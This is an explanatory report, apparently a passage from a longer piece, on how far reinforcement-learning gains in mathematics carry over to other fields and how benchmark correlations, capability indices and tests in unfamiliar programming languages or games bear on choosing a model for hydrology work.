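Yang and colleagues got a different result for simulation. Training on 1,000 problems about tables raised simulation accuracy by 14.6 points, even though the training included no simulation problems. The same amount of mathematics training raised it by only 5.0 points, and mathematics was among the domains that helped the others least. Yang and colleagues used different data from Cheng and colleagues and smaller models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

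*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training on mathematics helped other subjects more than training on code, database queries or general reasoning did, with an improvement of 25.9 points on general reasoning. These figures are based on minimum accuracies guaranteed by theory, which can rise by more or less than the actual accuracy.

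The order of training also affects accuracy. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained models on mathematics, science and logic one after another. Average accuracy was 70% for the best order and 56% for the worst. Mathematics scores were highest when the domains came in a particular order, while science and logic scores were higher when the problems were mixed.

These experiments disagree too much to support a general ranking of which subjects help which, so someone who knows only that a developer used a lot of mathematics cannot predict the effect on hydrology. Mixing subjects is a safer choice. Yang and colleagues found that training on all six domains together beat training on any single domain on each of the six tests. Knowing how varied the training was would therefore be more useful than knowing how much of it was mathematics.

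### The difficulty of the target test

The size of a gain also depends on how many answers the model was getting wrong and how many of those it was capable of getting right. For *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that generate unlimited problems of more than 100 types, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on one category at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised its score from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% in geometry. But training on algebra or on games lowered its score by about 2 points on ARC, a set of abstract pattern puzzles.

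Stojanovski and colleagues then trained the same model on their algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems and tested it on two established benchmarks. Its score on GSM8K rose from 76.2% to 76.7%, a change smaller than the standard error. On the harder MATH benchmark, its score rose from 48.5% to 58.2%. The same type of training raised the MATH score of another 3-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by only 1.1 points. A study that used only GSM8K, or only Llama, would have found almost no transfer.

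The disagreement most relevant to the hydrologist is over GPQA Diamond, whose questions need scientific knowledge as well as reasoning. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, mathematics training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 15.1 points. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen3 family on 5,000 mathematics problems, and its score stayed at 43.4%. The score of an 8-billion-parameter version rose from 40.9% to 43.4%.

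The larger model was trained on almost ten times as many problems, and it may also have known more science, in which case better reasoning would help it more. Chance could also explain part of the gap. With 198 questions, the standard error of a score near 43% is about 3.5 points, and Yin and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.4%, 47.5%, 45.0% and 43.4% at successive stages of the same training run. Their result is compatible with a small gain or loss, but hardly with a change of 15 points.

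Training on science itself can help. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, with a small language model grading its answers against a checklist. The trained model's GPQA Diamond score rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

Some apparent transfer may come from a model learning to format its answers correctly. Yin and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter base model often wrote code with the symbols for a new line instead of actual line breaks, so the code would not run. Converting the symbols raised its score on MBPP, a programming test, from 9.8% to 43.1% without any training. If they had scored the original replies, reinforcement learning on mathematics would have appeared to teach far more programming than it did. Mathematics training still raised the corrected score to 65.7%, so formatting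 does not explain the whole gain. The researchers also examined the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers in mathematics and found that training reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% to 19.6% of the questions, while format errors were rare throughout.

### Answers without a key

Much of a hydrologist's work ends in a written judgement that a program can't check against a stored answer. Yin and colleagues compared training on problems that a program can check with training on requests that have no single correct answer. They trained copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. For mathematics problems, a program checked the final answer. For ordinary chat requests, such as help with a school science project, a reward model (a second model trained on human preferences) scored the whole reply. They measured the quality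 of open-ended replies with AlpacaEval 2, in which another language model compares each reply with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins, adjusted for reply length.

| Test | Before training (%) | After mathematics (%) | After chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
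| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Training on chat requests improved mathematics and code scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, although only 4.4% of the requests were mathematical. Mathematics training helped much less with open-ended tasks, raising the score to less than half the level reached by chat training.

Training on more problems with checkable answers did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which another group had trained on 46 times as many questions, drawn from many subjects, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. A model already trained as a chat assistant may gain less from mathematics training than a base model does. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics training raised its open-ended score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while chat training raised it to 35.1%. The base model's larger gain may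 have come partly from learning to reply like an assistant, which the Llama model could already do.

The judges here were language models, which can score replies that sound good higher than replies that are correct. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores (8.9% after mathematics and 21.9% after chat) but still gave the same model the higher score. Neither judge can replace a professional who checks a report against the data. The result suggests that the hydrologist can expect more transfer to calculations with a definite answer than to decisions about what a drawdown curve means or how to explain the uncertainty to a town council.

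### New skills or better use of old ones

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities a model gained in its first stage of training. If they are right, practice in mathematics could help a model make better use of the hydrology it has read, but could not teach it more hydrology.

The arithmetic of GRPO gives this view some support. If a model has a 25% chance of solving a problem, a group of eight answers will contain both right and wrong ones about 90% of the time, so the model usually learns something. If its chance is 0.1%, only about 0.8% of groups will contain a right answer, and training will rarely have a success to reinforce.

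Experiments also support this. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved even when the rewards were random or wrong, or when training used a single example. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on 1,000 chat requests raised the 4-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score from 71.6% to 76.4%. So few requests, almost none of them mathematical, are unlikely to have taught it much new mathematics.

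Researchers test the claim with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is right. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the original model should catch up when it has many tries. Yin and colleagues tested a model before and after mathematics training, giving it up to 32 tries at each of 90 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Training raised its score from 7.7% to 14.3% on a single try, and from 33.3% to 38.9% with 32 tries. The original model needed between two and four tries to match one try by the trained model, so a large part of the benefit was reliability. The original model did not catch up completely with 32 tries, although it solved two more of the 30 problems from the 2026 competition than the trained model did (36.7% against 30.0%).

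Cheng and colleagues found stronger signs of new skill on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues, for example, who lives in which house. Their trained models solved puzzles that the original models could not solve even with many tries. These puzzles are probably rare in the first stage of training, and the models had practised them directly. Reinforcement learning may therefore be able to build a skill when the training problems require it, but this result does not show that a new skill carries over to other subjects.

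In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) compared single-try and many-try accuracy in models that interpret medical images, to separate what reinforcement learning adds from what the models had learned by imitation. Based on their findings, they took a model that already had medical training and then applied reinforcement learning with a small set of medical questions. This order makes sense if reinforcement learning needs some existing ability to work on.

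Reliability is useful in itself to the hydrologist because she often cannot tell which of several attempts is right. But if the model has never learned that a certain rock type violates the formula's assumptions, better reasoning is unlikely to produce a warning about it.

### From small open models to the ones people use

The models in these experiments are small and openly available, with 1.5 to 35 billion parameters. Researchers choose them because they can afford to train them many times and can control what the training contains. Most of the controlled experiments cover a single subject, use between 1,000 and about 47,000 problems, and test short questions with no outside tools. A leading commercial model starts with far more knowledge and goes through much longer post-training on many subjects. Its developer does not disclose most of that training. Transfer could be stronger in such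 a model because better reasoning would have more knowledge to draw on. The studies cannot settle this, and Hu and colleagues found no clear trend towards better transfer in the larger models they compared.

Developers also need to rely less on transfer than they once did. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes reinforcement learning applied directly to medical, financial and legal tasks, with language models judging the answers instead of a fixed answer key. It supports using inexpensive judges that make some mistakes. If commercial developers train this way, a good result in law or medicine may come from practice in those fields, and would not be evidence of transfer from mathematics.

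This makes C − B harder for the hydrologist to estimate. If a developer has trained its model directly on groundwater problems, the model could do as well on them as on mathematics, even without transfer. If progress comes mainly from such field-by-field training, as some researchers believe, a small profession may have to wait longer than medicine or law for a model that does well on its problems. A model could score highly on mathematics in either case.

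## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Besides running training experiments, researchers can compare models' published scores across subjects. If the models that lead in mathematics also lead in code, science and every other tested subject, there is some reason to expect them to lead in an untested field such as hydrology.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. It then measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.68 for pairs from different categories and 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

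Epoch AI reports 17 benchmarks in its summary but 15 in its description of the analysis, which also swaps the figures for agreement within and between categories. The summary's order is more plausible, since scores on two mathematics tests should agree better than scores on a mathematics test and a coding test.

Odds are easier to use than correlations. If scores on both tests roughly follow a bell curve, two standard formulas give the chance P that the model ahead on one test is also ahead on the other:

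r = 2 sin(πρ/6)

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For ρ = 0.68, r is about 0.697 and P is 0.5 + 0.771/3.142, or about 75%. For ρ = 0.79, r is about 0.804 and P is about 80%. A coin toss would give 50%, so most of the agreement remains when the subject changes. The 75% is close to the 76% Zhang and colleagues found for smaller models before giving every model the same practice.

However, 75% is an average over all pairs of models, including pairs that are far apart. The hydrologist is more likely to be choosing between two leading models with similar scores. If one model leads the other by d standard deviations on the first test, its chance of also leading on the second is

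P = Φ(rd / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With r = 0.697, a lead of two standard deviations gives a 92% chance, but a lead of 0.2 gives only 55%.

Some of the correlations also come from very little data. Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, swapping two adjacent models in one ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9.

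### Models from different years

Including both old and new models inflates the correlation between benchmarks, because models released many years apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI points out that METR's time-horizon measure, for example, covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025.

In an invented example, scores on two tests rise with the models' release dates, and this trend alone gives the scores on each test a standard deviation of 20 points. Individual models also depart from the trend with a standard deviation of 10 points, independently on the two tests. The correlation between the tests is then 20²/(20² + 10²) = 0.8 across all the models, but zero among models released on the same day.

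Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of release date from real scores. He took 19 models that had results on the same five benchmarks, fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71, so a model that scored well for its release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others. Release dates therefore explain only part of the agreement. Model size may explain some of the rest, because developers often release large and small models at about the same time. The estimate is rough because it uses only 19 models.

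Even if two tests rank models in the same order, the hydrologist can't infer from that how often a model will succeed at her work. Three models might score 95%, 90% and 80% on GPQA Diamond and produce acceptable pumping-test analyses 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The rank correlation would be 1, but the best model would still fail on 70% of her jobs. A correlation can help her choose a model, but she can't calculate C − B from it.

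### A single dominant dimension

Researchers often summarise these correlations with principal component analysis (PCA). They start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the overall size of the weights fixed. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation.

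If K benchmarks are on a common scale and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance (the total variation in scores) is

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

When five benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.71, the first component explains 77% of the variance, which is the share Krakauer reports after removing the time trend. Before he removed it, the share was 90%, which implies an average correlation of about 0.88. (He gives 0.82 for comparison, but that figure matches his average over a different set of eight benchmarks.) A large first component is thus mostly another way of expressing a high average correlation, not separate evidence that models have a general ability.

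Other studies have found a similar pattern using PCA or factor analysis, a related method. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the first component accounts for 79.4% in a recent group of leading models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies. The first had an average correlation of 0.56 and found three abilities (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning), while the second had an average correlation of 0.73 and found one general ability. By comparison, Krakauer says the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in tests of human cognition.

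In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham analyzed benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. The first component captured about half the variance, a smaller share than in studies of fewer benchmarks. His data included tests of video, computer use and games, which may be why. GPQA Diamond had the largest weight, and all the weights he lists are positive, so doing better on any of those tests raises a model's value on the component.

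Burnham's second component had positive weights on several tests of agentic work and negative weights on two vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so he named it "Claudiness". It was barely larger than the second component in random data of the same shape. If Burnham's component is real, two models with the same general score could still differ in their usefulness to the hydrologist, since one might be better at running her analysis software and the other at reading scanned drilling logs.

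Krakauer also looked for specialised skills beneath the general component. After he subtracted that component, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He interprets this as evidence of distinct groups of skills that the general component had masked. But the subtraction alone would produce a similar average. Because the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, each model's five remainders sum to nearly zero, which forces the average correlation to about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative, such as 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and 0.53 between GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval.

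### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI reduces the general dimension to one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%.

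Software adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula matches the known scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula can then estimate the missing scores. In their units, GPT-5 at high effort has a capability of 2.65, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 2.22 and the original GPT-4 has 1.60. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.25 and a slope of 4, GPT-5's predicted score is σ(4 × 0.40), or 83%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is 47% and GPT-4's is 7%.

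We can estimate a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on, as long as other models have been, because their scores determine the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an ECI value into an expected score. The hydrologist can look up a model's ECI value, but she cannot convert it into a success rate on pumping tests because she has no difficulty or slope for them.

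The formula fits fairly well where there is enough data. On average, it explained 71% of the variance in scores (R² = 0.71) for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues calculated these figures from the same scores they used to fit the formula, so its predictions for missing scores are probably less accurate. Errors can also be large with an R² of 0.71. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error is 20 × √(1 − 0.71), or about 11 points.

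Ho and colleagues also tried to predict a measure that was not part of the index. METR, a research organisation, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Capability predicted the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks is better than relying on one. However, METR's tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and computer security, which developers have strong reasons to train for.

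The formula's errors show some of the differences between models that a single number doesn't capture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and computer security. It also warns that a highly specialised model can have a low general index even if it is very capable in its own field, and that developers can raise a model's index by optimising for particular benchmarks.

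The size of a lead on the index is harder to interpret than the order of the models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that the spacing between models depends on the choice of σ. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data just as well but would space the models differently. He calculates that the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. The hydrologist can reasonably use it to make a shortlist, but she should not treat a ten-point lead as a fixed amount of extra skill.

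### One ability or many separate ones

Burnham describes two kinds of world that would produce these correlations, and benchmark scores would look much the same in both. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on very different tasks, so a developer that improves this ability improves the model on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things.

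If scores rise together for a deep reason, models get better at groundwater problems as they get better at mathematics, even if no developer has thought about groundwater. If the reason is contingent, they get better at groundwater problems when a developer pays for suitable training data. The hydrologist could then infer little about her own field from benchmark correlations, since people mostly test models on subjects that developers already work on.

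Some AI systems have had narrow abilities and others broad ones. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next token of fairly unselected web text, yet they beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

In August 2026, Epoch AI returned to the question in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, which sets out both explanations without choosing between them and says there may be no definitive answer. It mentions some findings that could point to a deeper common cause. Until METR's test became too easy for the best models, the logarithm of the time horizon closely tracked the ECI. Models have also improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that they are unlikely to have practised. The correlations that remained after Krakauer removed the time trend are compatible with a common cause, as is the transfer between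 mathematics and code in training experiments. A common cause, if there is one, could be something like IQ in humans, or the length of text over which a model can reason coherently, which would help with long tasks in any field.

Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent explanation. One piece of evidence, which he considers weak, is that Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability improved performance in every field. This is not decisive either, because developers might pay for such data even if training on it also helped in other fields.

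In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, Goel (who writes as shash42) explains how developers could raise scores on so many tests separately. They no longer need a benchmark's questions, because they can commission or generate similar training data from a description of the question type. But there are far more kinds of task than anyone can describe and train for, and people find new uses for a model as soon as it becomes capable, so they keep finding gaps in what it can do.

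Goel does not claim that skills are entirely separate. Models often cope with new combinations of familiar tasks, and Goel treats generalisation as a matter of degree that depends partly on how far a task is from the training data. The essay is based on observation and reports no experiments, but it gives the hydrologist a reason to ask how far her task is from anything a developer is likely to have trained for.

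Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a single general ability. Krakauer notes that correlations can also arise when tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities, an idea Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916. Suppose there are 1,000 independent, equally important abilities, and each test draws on 700 of them at random. Two tests would share about 490 abilities, so their correlation would be about 490/700, or 0.7, without any general ability. If models work this way, transfer to hydrology depends on how many of the skills it requires are also used in the subjects developers train for.

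Scores may also rise together partly because language models resemble each other. Lewis compares this to the resemblance among human brains and argues that it produces a common dimension. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they may share strengths and weaknesses.

### Predicting with more than one number

One extension of the index, from the late summer of 2026, rates each model on four abilities, which correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-and-answer tests. It predicted left-out scores much better than a version with one ability. But 94% of the possible scores were missing, and the calculations produced a consistent set of four abilities only after the developers added assumptions, such as that a new release is usually better than its predecessor. The extension also allows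 a strong ability to compensate for a weak one, though a task such as a pumping-test analysis may need several abilities at once. The version designed for such tasks did not reach a stable solution.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts with the demands of each task instead of the correlations between models. Its method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates each question on 18 scales, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of different sciences. Ratings run from 0, for almost no demand, to 5 and above. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version of ADeLe covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

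The researchers profile a model's abilities by recording how often it succeeds at each level of each demand. They also train a program to predict, from a new question's 18 ratings alone, whether the model will answer it correctly. Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, says in *ADeLe* that the method can also link a model's failures to specific weaknesses.

The ADeLe Team argues that correlations between models cannot reveal an ability that all models have or all models lack, because it does not vary between them. If all current models misinterpreted data from fractured rock equally badly, neither PCA nor the ECI would show it, but tasks chosen to require that skill would.

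The team tested the predictions on 15 models using AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.82 for new questions from tasks used to train the program and 0.80 for questions from tasks it had not seen. The small drop suggests that the ratings capture something that applies beyond a single type of test.

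AUROC also measures only ranking, so a program could sort the hydrologist's jobs correctly from easiest to hardest and still overestimate the model's success rate on all of them. The test included no models newer than OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and took its questions from existing benchmarks. None of the 18 scales is specific to groundwater, so a model's profile may not reveal a gap in its knowledge of a particular type of aquifer.

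The ratings can also show whether a benchmark tests what its makers claim. The ADeLe Team compared the list of demands that each of 14 benchmarks was supposed to test with the list of demands its questions actually made. At most 40% of the demands on the two lists combined appeared on both. For nine benchmarks, including one based on the US law school admission test, the lists had no demands in common. A benchmark's name is therefore a poor guide to how closely its questions resemble a hydrologist's work.

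Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether benchmarks for a particular skill predict anything that general capability does not. They ran 23 open models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and on eight other tasks that should need common sense, such as working out what a character wrongly believes, recognising sarcasm or judging whether the events in a story are physically possible.

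Commonsense scores were poor predictors of which model would be best for a task. Typically, only about one of the top three models on a benchmark was also among the top three on a task, and a model's place differed by six on average between the two rankings. Some correlations were negative. After the researchers controlled for model size, model family and scores on three tests of other abilities, no correlation remained statistically significant. But with only 23 models and so many controls, they could easily have missed a real effect.

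A second analysis gave a more favourable result for some tasks. Gevers and Daelemans predicted each model family's scores from the other five families, first using size and the three control tests, then adding the commonsense scores. Adding the commonsense scores raised R² from about −0.28 to 0.48 for false beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 for physically possible stories. (A negative R² means the predictions were worse than using the average every time.) For sarcasm and a test of emotional understanding, R² stayed below zero in every version.

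Matching a benchmark to a task by subject did not improve predictions overall. Benchmarks about social situations, for example, were not consistently better at predicting social tasks. Corrected versions of the benchmarks predicted the tasks no better than the originals. The models were fairly old and some of the tasks had only 30 to 60 questions, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. But the hydrologist should not assume that an earth-science benchmark would predict a model's pumping-test work better than GPQA Diamond does.

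## Tests on material the models are unlikely to have practised

Tasks absent from a model's training data could help show whether its scores in different subjects rise together because of one underlying ability or because of separate work on each subject. Developers disclose so little about this data that outsiders can only infer that a task is unfamiliar, for example because it seldom appears online, because it was invented recently, or because models fail it without the document that explains it.

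A task can also be new in one respect and ordinary in the others. The hydrologist may have a familiar problem but data in an unusual file format. Her regulator may have introduced new rules for setting pumping limits. The well may tap a limestone that nobody has described in print, so the model lacks facts about it. Or the drawdown may fit none of the standard formulas, so she needs a new method. A model that can handle an unusual file format may still fail to find a new method.

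### Familiar problems in obscure programming languages

Programming allows a controlled comparison, because researchers can pose the same problem in a language that is common in models' training data and in one that is rare there. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list. The models had to solve them in Python and JavaScript, and again in five esoteric languages, whose inventors made them awkward on purpose. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a strip of memory cells and change the numbers in them. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play's dialogue.

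The models are unlikely to have seen much code in these five languages. GitHub, the largest public store of code, has 684,596 projects tagged as Python, but only 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 tagged as Shakespeare. Model developers also have little commercial reason to train on any of the five.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than nine (11.2%) in any of the esoteric languages. The model that solved nine did so in Befunge-98, whose programs run in two dimensions across a grid, and it had up to five rounds to see what its code did and revise it. No model solved any problems in Whitespace. The models had the full documentation of each language, and adding three worked examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average.

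The problems were ordinary, and only the notation and rules of the languages were new. The gap between 100% and 11.2% reflects how hard the languages are to use as well as their unfamiliarity. Even people with a lot of practice find it harder to sort a list in Brainfuck than in Python. Sharma and Chopra consider the languages' awkward design a more important cause of difficulty than their rarity.

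### The same languages with a workspace

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) used a different set-up to test six agents on four of the five languages. Each agent was a model with software that let it edit files and run programs. It kept the same workspace for all 80 problems in a language and could run its code any number of times. It then had three attempts at each problem's hidden tests, and after each attempt it learned only how many tests it had passed.

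| Agent | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Average of four esoteric languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 78.2 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 11.3 |

GPT-5.4 at this effort setting took part in both studies. In March it solved none of the Whitespace problems and at most two of the Shakespeare ones. In June it solved all 80 in both languages. The model was the same, so most of its earlier failure came from the set-up. The low score of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is probably due to the model rather than the set-up. Kimi ran in different software from the rest, but when Sharma and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in that software on two of the languages, both did about as well as before.

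The agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python repair tasks, lie within 6.6 points of each other, while their scores in the esoteric languages span 88.4 points. Kimi K2.5, for example, was only three points behind the leader on SWE-bench Verified but fell much further behind in the esoteric languages. The order of the agents carries over better than the size of the differences, with a rank correlation of 0.6 between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 0.89 between the esoteric languages and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work on a computer's command line, which suggests that skill with tools matters here. Six agents are too few for a precise estimate, and the SWE-bench scores come from the developers. The faulty tests and contamination in that benchmark may also have narrowed the differences between its scores.

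### Turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98 problems, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the code instead of writing it directly. This technique is called metaprogramming, and nothing in their instructions suggested it. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters, and this version passed.

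The technique works because Python can do the bookkeeping. Someone writing Brainfuck by hand has to remember which memory cell holds which number and where the program currently points, and one small edit can make all of that wrong. A Python program can name each cell and reuse the same tested function whenever it needs to add or print a number.

When Sharma and colleagues banned metaprogramming, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Allowing JavaScript or Rust in place of Python preserved most of the benefit, so the agents needed a familiar language, but it did not have to be Python. Even without metaprogramming, GPT-5.4 solved far more than the five problems it had solved in March, so running code freely and keeping files from one problem to the next also helped.

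The researchers then tried to pass the technique on to weaker agents. Some received written advice to build a generator, reuse its parts and test them. Others received this advice and a small library of working Python functions for jobs such as assigning memory cells and printing numbers. The library contained no solutions to the benchmark's problems.

| Agent | Brainfuck problems solved alone | With advice | With advice and library |
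|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the technique once someone had built the parts, but could not build them from a description. Haiku could do neither. Letting the models run their code more times did not make up for this. Opus solved more problems with more runs, while Haiku stayed near the bottom.

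For the hydrologist, the closest parallel is a groundwater modelling package with an unusual input format. A strong agent could write a Python script to produce the input file, then run the package and correct the script until the file loads. A weaker agent may benefit more from a colleague's working scripts than from a page of instructions. The agents in these experiments could see at once whether their code ran and what it printed, but an agent interpreting a drawdown curve has no such immediate check.

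### Rarer languages and an undisclosed game

Models have much less trouble with a milder change of language. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which it developed with METR, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The model can run the original, read its documentation and try some of the tests, but about a third are hidden. It solves the task only if its version produces exactly the same output as the original on every test.

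Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Even the best AI versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so they do not count as solutions under the strict rule.

For its leaderboard, Epoch AI has models rebuild each of 15 programs in two languages, usually Go, which is mainstream, and Ada, which has much less public code. Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that models do nearly as well in the rarer languages. However, Ada looks and works much like other conventional languages, so a model has far less to work out than in Brainfuck. The programs are also open source, so a model may remember how the original works and use that in either language. When Epoch AI screened for this, it found that models had rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed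 on others they did show signs of having memorised. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

Secrecy is another way to keep developers from preparing for a test. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the model has to find the best move in each. A program creates the positions by playing random moves to the middle of a game, and keeps only the positions that have one best move. Epoch AI does not publish the game's name, the instructions or any example. The improvement Epoch AI has seen in models' results is therefore unlikely to come from practice on these puzzles.

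However, models have probably read a lot about a well-known game, including its rules and common tactics, so only the positions and the details of the variant are likely to be new. Because of the secrecy, nobody outside Epoch AI can judge how close the variant is to the ordinary game. The puzzles are better evidence that models can apply familiar rules to new cases than that they can learn new rules.

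### Learning a game by playing it

A hydrologist might accept a poor first analysis from a model that improved each time she corrected its work. Epoch AI's *EBR-bench* tests a similar ability by having models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes missions. Models receive the rulebook, a card database and a map, so they have to learn the strategy rather than the rules. They can keep notes from one playthrough to the next. Epoch AI scores them on 21 objectives and counts only the last playthroughs, which leaves the models free to experiment in the earlier ones.

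When the board game test launched in July 2026, the models did not improve with practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) attributes much of their difficulty to fatigue, a penalty that removes cards from the player's deck. The game's day ends when the deck is empty, so losing cards leaves fewer rounds to play. An expert human loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards a round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 cards a round and got about eight rounds, and neither figure improved over 30 playthroughs.

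The models also experimented little. Players choose a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst, but the models kept returning to the same few types of deck. A strategy guide from an experienced player raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more. Epoch AI took the results as evidence that models "remain fairly limited by their training distributions".

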